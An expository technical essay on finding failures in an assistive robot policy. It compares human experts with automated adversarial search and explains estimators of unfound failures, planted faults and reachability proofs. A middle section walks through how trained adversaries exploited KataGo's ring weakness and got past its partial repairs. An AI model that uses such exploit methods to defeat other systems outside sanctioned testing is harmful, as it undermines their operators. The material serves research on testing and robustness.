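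Goel and colleagues measure damage as the largest relative drop in success rate on any shape the search tried. If a robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the normal object and 20 per cent with the worst shape, the drop is 75 per cent. They also report the median increase in surface complexity over the ten worst shapes.

| Task | Drop, model's handles | Drop, person's handles | Added complexity, model | Added complexity, person |
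|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | 76.3% | 63.4% | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.9% | 98.9% | 1.517 | 0.054 |
| Inserting a plug, using positions only | 67.4% | 73.95% | 0.286 | 0.096 |
| Inserting a plug, using a 3D scan | 77.7% | 71.7% | 0.358 | 0.155 |

The model and the person each did more damage on two of the four tasks. The comparison favors the person more if added complexity is treated as a rough measure of unnaturalness. In grasping, the model's shapes did more damage with less added complexity. The person's shapes did the same for the drawer and for the plug with positions only. For the scanned plug, the model's shapes did more damage but also added more complexity, so neither set was better on both measures. This comparison is only approximate, because the damage figure comes from the single worst shape and the complexity figure from ten.

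Goel and colleagues suggest that the model did well at grasping because it could identify important contact areas that people may overlook. They attribute the different results for the two plug-inserting robots to what each robot senses. The first receives only positions, so a change of shape affects it through physical contact, and the person had put the handles on the parts that touch. The second receives a scan of the plug, and the model had chosen visually distinctive parts.

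This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Goel and colleagues also say that the model handles manufactured parts such as USB connectors badly, probably because it saw few of them in training, yet it beat the person on the scanned plug. The plug results appear to come from a single plug, whereas the grasping figures are averages over 22 objects, so a slightly different choice of handles might have reversed the plug results.

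For grasping, Goel and colleagues ran a control in which they drew the handles at random from the candidate points and used the same optimiser. The drop was 68.4 per cent, five points more than with the person's handles. Moving random handles at random, without the optimiser, gave a drop of 63.3 per cent, almost exactly the person's figure. On these objects, then, the person's choice of handles added nothing detectable in the score, while the model's choice added about eight points over chance. There was no such control for the drawer or the plug. The choice of handles clearly mattered for the drawer, since the person's and the model's results differed by 37 points.

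In the manual version, the person only marked the handles and the optimiser found the damaging shapes, so none of this shows how well people would do without a search. Somebody working alone would have had to imagine each shape and try it.

Goel and colleagues also reran the search with a limit on how far the handles could move on average, which is like setting a minimum naturalness. With the person's handles, the drop for the drawer shrank from 98.9 to 44.7 per cent, so much of that damage depended on larger changes. For the plug with positions only, it shrank from 73.95 to 60.9 per cent. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on how much distortion is allowed.

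The failures also occurred on a real robot. Goel and colleagues printed two of the deformed plugs in plastic and had a robot arm try each one 40 times. It succeeded 90 per cent of the time with the normal plug, 22.5 per cent with the first deformed plug (25 per cent in simulation) and 55 per cent with the second (45 per cent in simulation). Retraining in simulation on the first deformed shape raised the real robot's success with it to 90 per cent, but this tests the repair only on the shape used for retraining. Goel and colleagues don't say whether a person or the model chose the handles for the printed plugs, so the real trials support the method but don't show which of the two chooses better.

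### Testers who steer the search

Software engineers tried dividing the work in a similar way a decade earlier, with a tool that lets a tester steer a search while it runs. They first evaluated it at a company that makes embedded software for industry. Very few of the engineers there took part, and those who did said the tests it produced were useful and that they would not have thought of looking at that kind of behaviour themselves.

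In *Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing* (2015), Marculescu, Poulding and colleagues followed this up with 58 master's students. The program under test sorts 60 points on a plane into clusters. To make a test by hand, a student dragged the points, chose the number of clusters, ran the program and saved the test if the result was interesting. With the search tool, the student used sliders to set the importance of six measures, such as how well separated the clusters were. The search then produced a new batch of tests, and the student could save some or move the sliders again.

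Every student used both methods for 45 minutes each, in random order, so a difference between the methods can't be due to one method having had better testers. The students saved 4,154 tests with the tool and 461 by hand, or about 72 and 8 per student. The totals are a poor measure of quality, because picking tests from a ready-made batch is much quicker than placing points. Marculescu and colleagues learned more by sorting all the tests into six groups by how the program behaved.

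| Group of similar behaviours | Tests made with the tool | Tests made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,392 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 293 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 75 |
| 6 | 0 | 58 |

The tool's tests and the handmade tests each covered two groups that the other missed. The tool produced nine times as many tests, but 29 per cent of the handmade tests were in groups where the tool had none. Marculescu and colleagues chose the number of groups, six, arbitrarily, and some of these differences would disappear with fewer groups.

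On one pair of measures, both methods produced a recognisable frontier, and the tool's frontier dominated the students'. However, the students reached behaviours that were missing from the tool's list. In the scratching task, the researchers compared people and search only on their frontiers.

The search missed some groups because it pushed each measure in a fixed direction, for example towards fewer clusters. The sliders could change a measure's weight but not its direction. Tests that went the other way scored badly and the search discarded them, whereas a student working by hand could keep any test that looked interesting. A search for robot failures has the same limitation. If the robot swings past someone's face without touching it and then scratches the itch, a person in the headset would notice at once, but the robot loses little reward, so the search is unlikely to pursue that motion.

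Marculescu and colleagues also reran the search with no one steering it and with equal weight on all six measures. These runs came closer to the optimum overall than the steered ones, so the students' steering changed which tests the search produced but didn't improve their scores. Marculescu and colleagues defend steering on the grounds that testers rarely know the right weights in advance. The students also rated the tool as taking more effort than working by hand.

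The experiment counted distinct behaviours rather than faults, so it can't show which method would have found more faults. Most of the students had no industrial experience and knew little about clustering. Specialists might have been better both at making tests by hand and at steering the search.

### A weakness that Go players had missed

In Go, far more people had a chance to find a failure. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a serious weakness in it that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever exploited.

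Wang and colleagues froze the Go program KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. They blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained again, and the second adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of such a game. The second adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that looked far enough ahead to outplay the best humans, but the adversary itself lost to human amateurs.

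Strong players may have missed KataGo's weakness because the adversary's strategy loses to competent human opponents, so they would rarely try it. Most of them were also using KataGo to improve their own play and had no reason to look for ways to break it. Years of public use by many people are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The same is true of a care robot whose users all want it to succeed.

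Unlike players, the search could query KataGo's network about any position and had the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, about 14 per cent of what KataGo's training had used. It also needed a way to avoid the run of early losses that stalled the chess attack described earlier, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough. A robot tester could do the same if the engineers saved earlier versions of the policy.

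People could exploit the weakness once the search had found it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied records of the adversary's games and played the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other players have since repeated the attack against KataGo and four other programs.

The adversary was much less adaptable. It had trained only against KataGo, and without further training it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues don't give matching win rates for people against these programs, so we can't measure the difference exactly. But a person who understood the idea could evidently adjust it to a new opponent. This suggests that robot testers who have watched the search's worst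 failures could, with little extra work, try them by hand on other robots to see whether the weakness is specific to one policy.

Repairs gave KataGo only partial protection. Its developer changed the training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way, and the original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as they had the first time, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against a repaired version of KataGo. Online players meanwhile found other arrangements of the ring, and the developer added those to the training too.

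Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version of KataGo. One of their adversaries won 65 per cent of games with another ring. A second used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91 per cent of games against a version that looked less far ahead. The search had found a new weakness with this trick, whereas people had extended a known one to new forms. Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. A new adversary still won 81 per cent of games against the result, using less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program.

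The ring attacks also show that failures are hard to count. Human players see them as one trick, and a novice who has learned to defend against one version can handle the rest. The program had to learn the defenses separately, so the rings are several failures if a failure counts as new when existing repairs don't deal with it. Five rings could therefore count as five discoveries or one, depending on the rule.

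### Which parts of the job suit people

Search did best where someone could define failure and where success required attempts that people would not normally make. The Go attack is the clearest example. In grasping, human insight helped so little that random handles did as well as people's.

People contributed most where they knew something that the search's scores or its guide left out. They reached cluster patterns that the scores discouraged, and they applied the ring attack to other programs. The person who chose the plug's contact surfaces may be another example, if Goel and colleagues' explanation is right. None of these studies shows unaided people beating a search on the objective it was optimizing.

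A tester could reasonably have people decide what to look for, use automated search to find it, and then have people examine the results and try them elsewhere. The evidence for this division of work is thin, consisting of an unknown number of people choosing handles, one class of students and one board game. A team with the money to check it on its own robot should run a proper comparison.

### How to run a fair contest

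Researchers who test language models have found two measurement problems that would spoil a contest between people and search. The first is giving the methods unequal numbers of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for one method of attack and 31 per cent for another. The first method had 392 tries at each goal and the second had one. An attack that works once in 100 tries will work at least once in 392 tries 98 per cent of the time, so the two figures can't show which method is better. The second problem is that a scorer's mistakes may differ between the things it compares. In their example, two systems each fail half the time and the scorer is 80 per cent accurate on both, but it reports failure rates of 46 and 60 per cent. Practitioners also doubt automated tools. Ren, Cheon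 and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed testers in China, and 11 of 15 had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on them, with complaints that they were inaccurate or didn't fit the work. A contest should therefore record the hours that people spend checking and sorting what a search produces.

For the scratching robot, a fair contest could run as follows.

1. Give both sides the same access. Freeze the robot's policy, and let the experts see both scores after every attempt, since the search receives them too. Both sides should have the same range of movement and the same episode length. If the search may practise on earlier versions of the robot, so may the experts. Neither side should see the other's failures until the end.

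2. Set the budget in money and report the number of attempts as well. Suppose that five experts work for eight hours each at 60 dollars an hour, which costs 2,400 dollars. At 5 cents per core-hour, the same sum buys 48,000 core-hours, or 74 complete RIGID sweeps. If an engineer at the same rate needs 30 hours to get the search working, only 600 dollars remain for computing, which is enough for 18 sweeps. Record the results at a quarter, half and all of the budget, because a side that starts slowly may still finish ahead. The setup cost also matters less if the team will test many later versions of the robot.

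3. Use several experts from outside the team that built the search. With only one, nobody can separate the strength of the method from the talent of the person. Include carers and people who need such a robot along with engineers, because they will think of different motions. Repeat the search with several random seeds, and report every expert and every seed separately before pooling them. Otherwise the best of five experts may end up against a single run, or the reverse.

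4. Score every attempt with one frozen scorer, then check that scorer on each side separately. The search has trained against a similar scorer, so its attempts are more likely to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Ask raters who don't know where the attempts came from to judge a sample from each side. Rearranging a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues then gives a corrected failure rate:

   true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

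Suppose the scorer marks 60 per cent of the search's attempts and 46 per cent of the experts' attempts as failures. Suppose also that the raters' judgments imply that, on the search's attempts, the scorer catches 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless attempts. The search's true failure rate is then (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50 per cent. If the scorer catches 76 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless attempts for the experts, their true rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), which is also 50 per cent. The search's apparent 14-point lead would then be due entirely to the scorer's errors.

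5. Count distinct failures as well as comparing frontiers. Rerun each failure in fresh episodes first, and count those that recur. Someone who doesn't know which side found them should then group them by a rule fixed in advance, such as whether one repair would deal with both. Because any grouping is partly arbitrary, repeat the count with a coarser and a finer one. If the number of kinds matters most, the search should be one that looks for variety, such as the quality diversity search that Zhao and colleagues built.

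6. Add an arm in which people and search work together on the same total budget. The experts might spend half the money finding promising motions, and the search would spend the other half making them worse. Run a control as well, in which a search with the same amount of computing starts from motions drawn at random. Without the random handles, nobody would have known that the person's choices in the grasping task were no better than chance.

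The team should also decide beforehand what it would do in response to each result. If starting from the experts' motions gives more kinds of failure than starting from random ones, the experts' knowledge is improving the search and is worth paying for again when the policy changes. If it makes no difference, the comparison with the experts' own arm still matters, because a few serious failures that only the experts found would justify keeping them, even if the search found ten times as many of its own.

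## Estimating how many failures remain unfound

When the search and the experts compete without seeing each other's failures, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose the search finds 30 kinds of failure and the experts find 12, with 6 kinds on both lists, so the team knows of 36. The search found half of the experts' kinds. If the experts' list is a fair sample of all the kinds that exist, the search found about half of all kinds, so there are about 60 in total.

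Biologists count the fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch, so the method has the name capture-recapture. This simple version tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, and Chapman's formula corrects for that:

estimated total = (30 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 57

That leaves about 21 kinds unfound. The usual formula gives this estimate a standard deviation of about 12, so the total could plausibly be anything from the 36 already known to about 80. The estimate also depends on how the team groups failures. If the team decides that one of the shared kinds is really two, the overlap drops to 5 and the number unfound rises to 29.

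### When testers find the same easy failures

The simple calculation assumes that what one side finds doesn't affect what the other finds, and that no kind of failure is easier than another for both sides to find. The second assumption is usually false. Suppose there are 100 kinds, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. The search finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 15 per cent of the hard ones, while the experts find 28 per cent and 8 per cent. On average, these rates produce the same counts as above, with 30 kinds found by the search, 12 by the experts and 6 by both. The formula still estimates a total of 57 kinds, which implies that 21 remain unfound, but the true number is 64.

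Failures that neither the search nor the experts could produce don't affect the estimate. If both work in a simulator that can't represent loose skin catching on the tool, the estimate will miss that failure however much their findings overlap.

The estimate can also be too high. The trial proposed earlier pays experts for beating the frontier, so they would have an incentive to avoid failures the search had already found, which would make the overlap artificially small. That trial is a good way to attack the frontier, but a tester shouldn't use its results for capture-recapture.

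*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's arrival in software inspection to 1992. Several inspectors read the same document for faults, and the overlap between their lists helps a manager decide whether to order another inspection. The estimates tend to be too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) attributes the underestimates to software development not fully meeting the method's assumptions. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial.

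Comparing one search with one expert is therefore not enough. If five experts work separately, the team can compare six lists of failures, including the search's, and should use a model that allows some failures to be easier to find than others. Most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed recommend such a model. Three runs of the same search with different seeds shouldn't count as three more testers, because they share an objective and will tend to find the same failures.

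It is less clear whether a team can correct the estimate from past experience. Wohlin and colleagues concluded that such a correction helped. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried adjusting estimates by the errors from other inspections, and reports that the approach has theoretical limits, which the data confirmed. A team that hasn't tested similar robots before can't make this correction, and should treat the 21 as a probable minimum.

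### The chance that the next test shows something new

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. Suppose a tester collects 200 failed episodes and sorts them into kinds. If 10 kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 10/200, or 5 per cent.

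This works because each of the 200 failures can be treated as if it had been found last and compared with the other 199. Ten of them would have been new, because none of the others is of the same kind. The next failure will be compared with 200 failures instead of 199, which makes little difference, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is about 10 in 200.

Many kinds of failure can remain unfound even when the next failure is unlikely to be of a new kind. If a hundred unfound kinds each account for one failure in 100,000, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is only 0.1 per cent.

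In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied this idea to fuzzers, programs that test software by running it on a very large number of altered inputs. He compares fuzzing to an ecologist's sampling of insects in a forest, and treats each route through the tested software's code as a species. His example is a run of the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads images.

| Time running | Inputs tried | Paths that appeared once | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
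|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

Neither period produced a crash, so a first crash would count as a new species. The chance that the next input reveals a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash.

The last column comes from a related estimate called Chao1, which uses the species that appeared once or twice to estimate how many have not appeared at all:

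number unfound ≈ (number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice)

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, which gives an estimate of about 1,430 unfound paths and 6,370 in total. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the earlier estimate was probably almost 1,000 too high. The error did no harm, since it gave the tester a reason to continue, but it shows how much these estimates can change.

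### Whose next test it is

Böhme notes that these statements hold only for inputs that AFL can generate. For security, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says the estimate covers only attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. Similarly, a Good-Turing figure from a robot search gives the chance that more of the same search will find something new, but not the chance that a care home resident will.

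Estimating the chance for residents requires observations from residents. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes this approach for software in beta testing, where ordinary users try a product before its release. If each report is one user's encounter with a defect, the share of reports whose defect was reported only once estimates how likely the next user is to meet a defect nobody has reported.

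This share, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. With 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3 per cent and the average true figure was 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was at or above the true figure in only 53 per cent of samples. With 100 reports, it was at or above the true figure in 89 per cent of samples. A manager deciding from a single sample therefore needs to add a safety margin. All of their tests used invented populations, so the method still needs to be tested on real reports.

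Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also argue that the estimate covers defects hidden behind other defects, because nobody can reach a hidden defect without first meeting the one in front. This stops being true once someone repairs the one in front. Suppose that 30 of 100 users of the scratching robot have to stop when a jerk of the arm sends it spinning. If every known kind of failure has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero. After engineers repair the spinning, those 30 users can continue their sessions, and all of them could meet a failure that nobody has seen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas do say that the estimate applies only to the software in its current state, so a tester has to collect new sessions after each repair.

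### Why a search that learns biases the estimate

The Good-Turing formula can give impossible probabilities for software, even when every input is random. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program whose hundredth run is the first to enter a rarely used section containing long chains of code. The number of code elements seen in only one run jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are 3, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this reduced the typical error to about a fifth. A scratching episode can also produce several new failures at once, for example if the robot hits the person's head, then presses too hard and never finds the itch. A tester should therefore count the episodes that contain at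 least one failure seen in no other episode, instead of adding up the failures.

A more serious problem is that both versions of the formula assume every test is drawn from the same distribution, which isn't true when the search learns as it goes. Fuzzers such as AFL keep the inputs that reached new code and build later inputs from them, so the chance of hitting a particular fault rises during the run. In 2018, Böhme tested this effect and found only a modest bias. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that estimators designed for random inputs substantially underestimate the true risk in such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop the search when it needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

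Nobody seems to have a reliable correction yet. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for fuzzers that learn. One gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program. The other two were too high on average, by factors of roughly 70 and 30. Overestimates are safer, but an estimate 30 times too high will rarely be low enough to justify stopping the search.

In RIGID, each simulated person learns from earlier episodes, and the refinement rule chooses new values of λ based on earlier runs, so a tester can't put the episodes into the formula. The tester can instead treat a whole training run as a single test. This means fixing the settings, drawing λ at random from the same range each time, and training 60 simulated people from different seeds. At 12 core-hours each, this takes 720 core-hours, slightly more than a normal sweep. If 6 of the 60 people each end up causing a kind of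 failure that no other does, the chance that another run would find a new kind is about 10 per cent.

### Collecting every type of situation

A tester can also ask how many samples it would take to see every type of situation at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who try to complete a set of picture cards by buying random packets. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use it in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* to decide when a collection of driving data contains every type of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in.

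The method starts from the types already in the data and their frequencies. It then adds one imaginary type, with a frequency that the tester chooses, and reduces the other frequencies slightly to make room. A computer draws random scenarios from this mixture until every type has come up, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of samples needed to see every type, including the imaginary one, in 95 per cent of attempts. If the real data contain more samples than that and no new type has turned up, the tester stops collecting.

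| Frequency of the unseen type | Samples needed, 15 highway types | Samples needed, 30 city types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,991 | 46,007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,966 | 47,876 |

Hauer and colleagues invented both sets of types for the experiment. The rarest type largely determines the answer. On the highway, the imaginary type is by far the rarest, so the result is almost the same as the bound for a trial with no breaches, about three divided by that type's frequency. In the city, some known types are already as rare as 1 in 10,000, so the imaginary type makes little difference.

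Because the samples come from real traffic, the method avoids the bias of a search that learns. But it can only rule out unseen types at least as common as the one the tester imagined. A type that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios would be absent from 2,991 samples 97 per cent of the time. The method also depends on someone noticing that a scenario is new. One of the data sets that Hauer and colleagues used has only six types because its creators listed them by hand and fitted every recording to the list, so no seventh could be discovered. Carers who record incidents on a form with six boxes would have the same problem unless the form also had room for a description.

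A tester who has a complete list of situation types can still miss failures within each type. Hauer and colleagues treat testing each type as a separate problem. For the scratching robot, 3,000 sessions might show every common way of holding out an arm, but a tester would still have to find which variations of each make the robot fail.

### Planting failures

All of these estimates use the failures testers have found to infer how many remain. A team can measure its search more directly by planting failures. Someone outside the team adds known faults to the system without telling the team what they are, and the team then counts how many its search finds.

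Suppose the search finds 16 of 20 planted faults, or 80 per cent, along with 30 kinds of real failure. If it is equally good at finding planted faults and real kinds of failure, there are about 30/0.8, or 37.5, real kinds, and 7 or 8 remain unfound. With only 20 planted faults, the 95 per cent range for the search's true success rate is 56 to 94 per cent, so the number of real kinds unfound could be from 2 to 23. The reasoning is the same as with the marked fish, but the team knows exactly how many faults it planted. The search can also use earlier results to choose later tests, because the method doesn't treat the tests as random draws.

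The weak point is whether the planted faults resemble real ones. In ordinary software, an engineer can change a line of code. A neural network has no such line, so the engineer needs another way in:

- A small program between the policy and the motors can replace the robot's action when a chosen condition holds, for example by pushing the tool forward when the elbow is higher than the shoulder.
- The engineer can retrain the policy with a reward that encourages a bad reaction in one situation. This gives a more natural fault, but it may change the robot's behaviour elsewhere.
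- The team can restore an old version of the policy that had a failure which engineers have since repaired. This is probably the best source, since somebody once found the failure to be real. Its drawback is that it contains only failures that somebody managed to find.

The engineer should confirm that each planted fault causes harm, and should plant only a few at a time. With too many, one fault may stop the robot before it reaches the next, making the search seem worse than it is.

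The faults should also vary in ways that affect how easily the search can find them. RIGID's discriminator ignores timing, so half the faults might depend on the arm's position and half on timing, such as a long pause. If RIGID found 9 of 10 position faults and 1 of 10 timing faults, its overall rate of 50 per cent would describe neither group. The engineers could use the two separate rates to decide which kind of search to add.

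### Testing every case in a small version of the problem

In a small enough version of the problem, the tester can find all the failures by brute force and then check how many the search finds. Arif and colleagues did this with their 1,296 combinations of corruptions, and Sorokin and colleagues did it with a grid of inputs for a parking system.

For the scratching robot, a tester could vary reach, speed and length of pauses, the three settings suggested earlier for combinatorial testing. With 20 levels of each, there are 8,000 combinations. Running each combination five times takes 40,000 episodes, about 13 per cent of the number in a RIGID sweep. If the grid shows eight kinds of failure and the search, limited to the same three settings, finds six of them, the search's recall is 75 per cent, measured on the robot's own failures rather than on planted faults.

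This figure applies only to the small problem with three settings. Six settings at 20 levels each would make 64 million combinations, and running five episodes of each would take about 1,000 times as many episodes as one sweep. Describing a real arm movement takes far more than six numbers. The search will probably do worse there, so the 75 per cent is best read as an optimistic limit, and the search should not be trusted to find nearly all the failures in the full problem.

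The grid can also miss failures between its points. If the pauses run from 0 to 10 seconds in 20 levels, the levels are about half a second apart, but the robot might fail only when the person moves within a tenth of a second of the robot's retreat. The tester can repeat part of the grid with finer steps and see whether new kinds of failure appear.

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, use a grid to make a more limited claim with a stated confidence. They cover a region of situations with small boxes and start runs from randomly chosen boxes. They call the region "almost safe" if only a small share of the boxes lead out of it. By the same arithmetic as for a trial without breaches, 299 clean runs give 95 per cent confidence that this share is at most 1 per cent. Their method tries to find the largest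 region in which the system stays safe, so a care home would learn where it can use the robot as well as how often it fails. However, they assume that the tester can control everyone else in the scene and observe everything that matters. In the scratching task, the robot doesn't know where the itch is, and the tester can't control a real person.

### What a passed test implies about its neighbours

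A grid of tests is only useful if the result at one point helps predict the results at nearby points. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that this is often not the case for self-driving software. Most test methods, they say, assume two properties that an autopilot may lack, rationality and determinacy. Rationality means that an autopilot that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. Determinacy means that if it completes a manoeuvre from the start, it could also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested lacked these properties.

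An autopilot without rationality could avoid a car that cuts in 10 metres ahead but hit one that cuts in 15 metres ahead, so testing the extreme cases would provide little evidence about the moderate ones. Li and colleagues conclude that it is currently impossible to obtain strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of autopilots, and they recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start.

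They also describe two ways a test can give the wrong result. A good vehicle can fail because the test puts it in a situation no vehicle could handle, such as another car cutting in too late for anyone to brake in time. A bad vehicle can pass because the test is so easy that even reckless driving is good enough. Both errors affect the count of failures. A hundred variations of the hidden arm, for instance, would make the list longer without giving the engineers anything to repair.

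Eight autopilots are a small sample for such a strong conclusion about guarantees, and a robot arm may behave more consistently than a car. A tester can check this easily by replaying milder versions of movements that the robot handled well, such as a jerk of the arm at 75, 50 and 25 per cent of its size, and by restarting successful episodes from the middle. If the robot fails any of these tests, the tester can't assume that the cases between two passed tests are safe, and even a fine grid of passed tests is much weaker evidence of safety.

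### Proof from the outside

A search gives an inner bound on the set of failures, because every failure it finds is real, at least in the simulator, and so belongs to that set. Reachability analysis gives an outer bound by calculating a set of states large enough to contain every state the system could reach. If that set contains no harmful state, the system cannot fail within the model.

Suppose the robot's tool is 30 cm from the person's face. In one timestep, the tool can move at most 1 cm and the head at most 2 cm, so the gap can shrink by at most 3 cm. After eight steps, the gap must be at least 6 cm, whatever the policy does. If the worst run in a search brought the tool within 12 cm of the face in the same eight steps, the true closest approach is between 6 and 12 cm. More searching can narrow this range by finding a closer approach, as can a more careful analysis that proves a larger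 minimum gap.

In the simple calculation, the gap could reach zero after ten steps, so the analysis can't rule out the robot touching the face. A tighter bound requires including the policy in the analysis. If the analysis shows that the network never moves the tool towards the face in any of these states, the gap shrinks by at most 2 cm per step, and at least 10 cm remains after ten steps.

Ordinary software also has both kinds of bound. The code a fuzzer has already reached is a lower bound on how much of a program it could reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that analyzing the program's structure gives an upper bound, but that finding the exact amount efficiently would amount to solving the problem of software verification.

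Aircraft collision avoidance is a better candidate for proof than assistive robotics. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Researchers have compressed its large table of advice into small neural networks, which have become a standard test for verification tools. Each network takes a few numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft and both speeds, and outputs either no alert or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. According to Corso and colleagues, verifiers can prove properties of small networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this.

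Proving that the network gives sensible advice in every single situation still wouldn't prove that the aircraft stay apart. Each turn changes the situation in which the network gives its next advice, and a series of reasonable turns can end badly. A closed-loop proof has to follow the whole encounter:

1. Start with a box that contains every position, heading and speed the two aircraft might have.
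2. Find every piece of advice that the network could give anywhere in the box.
3. Move both aircraft in every way that the advice and the laws of motion allow, and draw a new box around all the results.
4. Repeat until the encounter is over, and check that no box contains a near collision. Corso and colleagues give an example of such a rule, under which two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

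The new box usually includes some states that the aircraft could never reach, and these lead to more unreachable states in the next round. After enough rounds, the box may grow large enough to include a collision even if the real system is safe. Splitting the first box into many small ones reduces the problem but takes more computation.

The proof also depends on its assumptions about everything outside the network. If the model has the other aircraft flying straight, the result doesn't cover one that turns. It also doesn't cover sensor errors, or delays before the aircraft follows the advice, unless the model includes them. Engineers can at least state reasonable limits on how aircraft move, because an aircraft of a known type can only turn and accelerate so fast.

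Limits on a person are much harder to set. If the model allows any movement a body can make, it includes someone lunging at the robot, and no policy can prevent contact. If it allows only movements like those in a set of recordings, the proof may not cover a resident with a tremor. The engineer also needs a reliable model of how the tool presses on skin and how the person reacts, and the state includes every joint of the robot and the person. A larger policy that works from camera images makes the analysis harder still, because the model has to describe every image the camera might produce.

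Engineers can get further by proving something narrower about a simple program placed between the policy and the motors. The program slows the tool near the face and cuts the power when the force exceeds 10 newtons. It may be short enough to verify completely, and the proof would cover any policy, including a retrained one, as long as the sensors and brakes work as the model assumes. The program would limit how hard the robot can push, but it would not stop a person from leaning into a stationary arm or make the robot find the itch, so testers would still have to search for those failures.

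## Testing over prolonged deployment

A program that cuts the power at 10 newtons protects a resident only while the force sensor is accurate. If wear makes the sensor read 20 per cent low, the program won't cut the power until the force reaches 12.5 newtons. A trial that ends before the sensor wears won't reveal this.

Long use also brings rare events. If a blanket catches on the tool once in 10,000 interactions, a trial of 80 episodes has a 0.8 per cent chance of including it. New residents arrive with conditions that nobody in the trial had. People tire during the day, so someone who holds an arm still in the morning may let it sag by evening.

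Residents also learn how the robot responds to them. One who discovers that leaning towards the robot gets a quicker scratch will lean more often, and behaviour C from the invented example becomes part of the daily routine. Another may learn to avoid the jerk that sends the robot spinning. A failure rate measured in the first week could therefore be too low or too high by the sixth month. RIGID's simulated people learn as well, but not over months of using the robot.

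When failures become more common, the tester needs to know whether the robot or the people have changed. One way to find out is to move a padded dummy arm through the same 20 motions every month. The dummy doesn't tire or learn, so if its results get worse, the robot has changed.

### An expert in place of months of use

He and colleagues used an adversarial expert as a substitute for a wider range of users and longer deployment. This is reasonable for testing extreme behaviour. Given enough time, residents will collectively make most of the movements an arm can make, and an expert can try the strangest ones in an afternoon. If one of these movements makes the robot spin, the engineers may find out years earlier.

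The expert's session can't show how often residents will cause failures, though, because the expert picks motions that cause collisions. If the expert causes ten collisions in an hour, that rate reflects the expert's skill, and residents might take anywhere from a week to a century to cause as many.

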